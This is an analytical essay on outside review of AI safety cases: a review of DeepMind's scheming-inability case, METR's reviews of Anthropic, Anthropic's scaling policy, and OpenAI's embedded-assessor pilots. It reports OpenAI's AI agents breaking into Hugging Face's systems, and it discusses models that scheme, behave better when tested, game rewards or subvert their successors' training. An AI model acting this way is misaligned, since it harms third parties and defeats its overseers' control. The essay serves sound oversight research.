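*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The team's six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

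They used a method called Claims, Argument, Evidence, which is designed for safety-critical systems. The author states a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports the smallest ones with evidence. The reviewer then checks whether each term has a clear meaning, whether the smaller claims would establish the larger one, and whether the evidence supports them. A reason to doubt any step is called a *defeater*. The author has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

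DeepMind's argument has two main premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The second is easier to defend than it may look, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. If DeepMind were 80% sure that each was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 96% sure that at least one was missing (1 − 0.2²). But that would provide very little assurance if a model could cause severe harm without having both.

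For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests that the model had failed. The reviewers asked how much more likely a model without the ability was to fail those tests than a model with it. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model lacks the ability, and a model without it fails a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks it to 95%. If a capable model would fail half the time because the test is so unlike real work, a failure raises that chance only to about 66%.

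Barrett and colleagues didn't put numbers on DeepMind's tests because they thought any figures would be too subjective. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in actual use. They also noted that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model was performing as well as it could. The two members who did this part said the exercise helped their own thinking, but they didn't find its output useful.

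The team praised much of DeepMind's work, including its clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to release the tests publicly. Most companies' public justifications for releasing a model are less explicit, which makes them harder to criticise in this much detail.

### How bad is "severe"?

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and said that society should decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to state what it is claiming to prevent. They set their own threshold for a single incident at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

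The missing definition affects the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth too. It said it supported this with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

They offered two counterexamples, both accidents that involved no stealth. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

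However, Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. It is still an example of serious damage under ordinary oversight. CrowdStrike does meet the threshold. One could argue that neither case counts under DeepMind's vaguer phrase about harming humanity. Until DeepMind sets a threshold, nobody can say whether these examples refute the premise.

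DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate scheming. That would fairly narrow the claim, but it wouldn't fix the premise as written, which says that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. To fix it, DeepMind would need to say how much damage counts as severe, which systems the model can affect, and which controls would stop a harmful change whether or not anyone had tried to hide it.

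Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified the intended main claim before the review began, and DeepMind was able to comment on a draft near the end. The paper's main text includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms. Anthropic corrected misunderstandings several times by answering questions during its review, so a longer exchange with DeepMind might have removed some of the objections to its case.

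### What the reviewers could not check

METR saw far more than the DeepMind reviewers did, but Anthropic had selected or written most of it. METR had to trust the company's computing estimates and its summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR interviewed one employee, which was a real check, but one person can't know everything a large company does. In 2025 METR considered using its own data to test Anthropic's monitoring systems, but after consulting the company's researchers, it decided that the data was too different from what those systems were meant to detect for the test to be informative.

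Barrett and colleagues lacked more basic information. They couldn't tell whether the "model" in the safety case included the tools and memory it might have when in use, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few DeepMind teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind hadn't published a full analysis of possible hazards or a description of who would supervise the model and how, so the reviewers spent part of their four person-months making their own versions. With closer contact with DeepMind, they might have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing material.

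Some of the missing information, such as a definition of severe harm, could probably be made public without much risk. For the rest, the reviewers recommended giving trusted outsiders controlled access, as Anthropic did with METR. The proposed NeurIPS disclosure tiers would also allow this.

However, private access makes a review harder for readers to check. When METR writes that private correspondence resolved an issue, readers have to take its word for it, whereas they can follow every step of the dispute over Knight Capital because both the argument and the objection are public.

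### Did criticism change a decision?

None of the four reviews is known to have stopped, delayed or reversed the use of a model. Anthropic's models were already in public use when METR published its conclusions. By the time of the May review, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research, so it isn't clear what decision their review could have changed. They judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is severe for an exploratory paper. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

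The reviews of Anthropic did lead to smaller changes. The company corrected its account of how it had trained Opus 4, revised its arguments, and said that METR's questions had helped to speed up some changes in its practices. These corrections were useful, and most forum critics achieve less. But a manager who wanted to carry on as before had little reason to change course. Anthropic could have ignored METR's objections, and METR endorsed the company's conclusion even while making its harshest objection, that the evidence on automated research was inadequate.

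### How external is METR?

METR is external in the sense that it did not write Anthropic's risk reports and published a finding unfavorable to the company. But it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it works on the same problems as Anthropic's safety researchers, with many of the same assumptions. A few METR employees also gave informal feedback on early drafts of the 2025 report before METR officially reviewed it.

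A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read all three reviews before publication. In 2025, METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and that the conclusions would not need its approval. In both 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general power to veto publication. Anthropic never used the veto, and the only change it obtained was the rewording of one minor point that revealed too much about training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

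Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back. The May review shows no sign of this, but outsiders cannot compare it with what METR would have written without the veto. METR wanted future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

The assumptions reviewers share with a company may matter more than their contract with it. In both sabotage reviews, METR agreed that if the risk from each of Anthropic's listed pathways was low, the overall risk was low. The DeepMind reviewers, whose expertise included system safety, worked out their own pathways to severe harm, partly to test whether the company's list of threats was complete. They also objected that product tests are never enough by themselves in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators also expect evidence about the organisation and its working methods.

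Those reviewers weren't complete outsiders either. SaferAI works on AI safety, and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's helped create Assurance 2.0, the wider framework the team used, so he had a stake in showing that it worked. But they weren't bound by a confidentiality agreement and had less to lose by annoying DeepMind. Unlike them, METR could ask the company how many people had really answered a survey. A company that wanted serious criticism would invite both kinds of reviewer.

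METR is separate enough from Anthropic to press for corrections, but it can penalize the company only through bad publicity, which Anthropic could have prevented by using its veto.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic sets out its rules for outside review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version introduced in February, outside review is required only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

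Version 3.4 sets a very high bar for "highly capable". Either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate dramatically, probably because of automated research. "Dramatically" means that one year brings at least as much progress as two normally would. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it at least 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

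Anthropic promises that once its models cross this threshold, at least one expert and disinterested outside party will review its risk reports. Until then, Anthropic itself decides whether they have crossed it. The May review showed how weak the evidence for such a decision can be. An employee survey that can't distinguish a 40% chance from a tiny one could lead the company to conclude wrongly that it doesn't yet need an outside reviewer.

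The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. According to Anthropic, since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, they have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the reviewers the company selects. This reduces the company's control over who criticises it. But the trustees are part of Anthropic's own governance, and they have to decide that a review is worth requesting.

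The trustees had an obvious opportunity to request an outside review in August 2026, when Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests. The trustees had not requested a review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thought they should at least do so next time.

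## Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic: who sets the terms

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic had chosen to give it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for a period, and to give them the same access to internal material as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

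OpenAI had a reputation to repair after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, but many safety researchers thought these fell far short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee can usually read old discussions or ask a colleague why the team dropped a test. The assessors can do some of this, within limits that OpenAI mostly sets.

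### Why work inside the company?

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then, the company's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor's training. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo says testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

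Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in this conclusion. But METR's experience supports it, because questions about training, rather than tests of the finished model, exposed Anthropic's mistake about Opus 4.

Embedding also gives assessors more time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

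Three people on site for six days makes 18 person-days. Apollo's new pilot has six people for four months, or roughly 520 person-days, nearly 30 times as many. That should let people read much more of the evidence themselves, if OpenAI lets them see it.

### What the four organisations agreed to do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, each with a different job.

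Apollo will look for "subversion", which means a model undermining the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

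The third claim is especially hard to establish. Suppose Apollo checks a random sample of 3,000 internal sessions and finds no attempt. If it would recognise every attempt, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In a million sessions, that allows for up to about 1,000 attempts. If the sample leaves out one team's sessions, the result doesn't apply to that team.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

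Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal workings during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December.

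Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the conditions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo's access. The main terms are:

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace; Transluce accepts no payment |
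| What assessors can see | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Who chooses interviewees | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest people | OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
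| Publication | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | One report, with results for released models only |

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it could make the company look bad.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused only a request for transcripts from one particular model, for example, readers would know where the evidence was thinnest.

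If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so some people with authority over the company will see anything withheld from the public.

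### What readers could learn from a censored report

Apollo faces an extra restriction on anything it hears from employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one team ran a model for three weeks with its monitoring switched off. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap without OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the team's name and the logs, but it could not ask Apollo to remove the finding just because it is embarrassing. Readers would still learn about the three-week gap, though they might have to trust Apollo's account of the evidence.

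If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. It could still write that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation relevant to the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Readers would know that the evidence for this claim was incomplete, but not whether the monitoring had been off for three weeks or ten minutes, or whether the problem concerned monitoring at all.

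A refusal would suggest that something was wrong, but how strongly depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose one in five of the statements that Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm reveals a serious problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of those and 30% of the rest, a refusal raises the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 40%. If OpenAI declines every request, readers learn nothing from a refusal. Readers could better judge what a refusal means if Apollo published the number of requests as well as the refusals.

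The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable is better for readers than METR's earlier terms in 2026, which let OpenAI or Anthropic block publication altogether. But the ban may be hard to enforce, since nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential and an embarrassing fact is often also a trade secret. OpenAI could cite confidentiality when it wants to cut a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

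Transluce's agreement has a more serious gap, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in every released model but missed it in the internal one, the Safety and Security Committee could learn about the failure, but the public report could cover only the successes. If Apollo is right that the Hugging Face problem arose well before release, this restriction may hide the most important results.

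### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It developed its rules with their input, to balance access against security and confidentiality. The security worry is reasonable, because someone with an employee's access to an AI company could copy valuable code or expose a weakness before anyone had fixed it, and every additional account is another target for hackers.

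The assessors also get much more access than outsiders usually do. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and hacking. It is now letting some assessors examine checkpoints and records from training, and its internal monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company argues this will help them find failures it hadn't anticipated.

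A short pilot is a sensible way to find out which permissions work. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The assessment would include information about how test results affect decisions to release a model, so an outsider could check whether anyone acts on a bad result.

But these arguments are better reasons to start small than to call the result employee-like access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

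### Slack, scope and pre-approved colleagues

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what the assessors have missed. She also complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where employees talk to one another.

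Access to Slack would be most useful for finding problems that nobody has written up. A test may be officially recorded as passed even though Slack messages show that three engineers doubted the result and ran out of time to repeat it. An assessor who doesn't know about those doubts won't know whom to interview. But full access would also expose many private conversations unrelated to safety. OpenAI could have met much of this objection by offering a search limited to certain channels and dates.

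If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps if the employee doesn't mind the company knowing, but not if they want to raise a concern without managers finding out.

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the pilots and thinks all four organisations are good choices.

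Apollo was still complaining after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result. The article doesn't say where Meinke made the remark, so it is fairly weak evidence of what went wrong. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo will struggle to assess its third claim, which concerns the use of models inside OpenAI and not just their training.

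### Money and other ties

Transluce addressed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for itself and its staff. But it still depends on OpenAI for computing power and workspace, and it hopes to return in 2027 with better access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company.

OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a vague confidentiality objection could keep out someone known for harsh criticism. Transluce could reduce that risk by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and why, without naming them.

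Apollo, by contrast, is tied to OpenAI through several joint research projects, including one that stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming. That experience makes Apollo a better assessor because it already knows where the difficulties are. It also means that Apollo may have to criticise methods it helped to test, or people it has worked with for some time.

Goodfire's position is the most commercial. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main purpose is to help the company's researchers debug and align their models. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values something besides a quick sale, but a potential buyer is still an awkward subject for an independent assessor, so Goodfire's praise of OpenAI deserves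 less weight than its criticism.

OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If all four organisations used the same standard, readers could compare the agreements line by line. OpenAI can now offer each organisation different terms, which Mother Jones sees as a sign that the assessments aren't truly independent. The magazine discloses that it has a conflict too, because its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

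### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the three were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

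All three see the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

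The three people OpenAI fired have an obvious grievance against it, so their account of its motives calls for caution. But the published terms confirm their basic point about access. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets, and it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone who helped a critic. To judge whether OpenAI was right to fire the three, outsiders would need to know what they shared, with whom, and what OpenAI had authorised.

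Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. For example, an engineer who isn't on the approved list might notice a fault in a safety test. If she contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before talking to her properly, and she knows that three colleagues who worked with outsiders have just lost their jobs. She may well say nothing, and then Apollo's report won't mention a declined attestation because nobody will have asked for one.

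### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other technology companies signed in September. It says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

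The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its assessor breaks a promise but not the law. In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing it to do anything. Both are partly right. Breaking a public promise to the White House would embarrass a company, but embarrassment is a weak penalty when the company expects a new model to earn billions.

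The commitment OpenAI describes covers its safety controls, not its published research. If its researchers published a paper on scheming that contained a serious statistical error, an assessor of those controls would have no particular reason to read it. The error would matter to the assessment only if OpenAI relied on the paper to show that a safeguard worked. Even then, OpenAI could replace the safeguard and leave the paper uncorrected.

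California has applied much stronger pressure by suing OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations.

A lawsuit can get around many of the limits on an embedded assessor. In American civil cases, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, including internal messages, and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can object, but a judge decides whether it must comply. California could therefore obtain Slack conversations that Apollo can't read, and could question employees who aren't on the approved list. If the state wins, OpenAI can't just reject the result.

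The suit is about the company's conduct, so published research would come up mainly as evidence. For instance, a paper that described a safeguard as reliable could matter if internal messages showed that its authors knew otherwise. The court would probably have little interest in an honest mistake, even one that had badly misled other researchers.

Court cases can also take years, a settlement can end one before the evidence comes out, and a judge may seal documents that contain trade secrets. Apollo's reports should appear much sooner. But neither the accord nor the lawsuit gives Apollo anything like the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. If Apollo found that a model had tried to subvert its successor's training, Apollo's main sanction would be to publish the finding, possibly without the evidence behind it.
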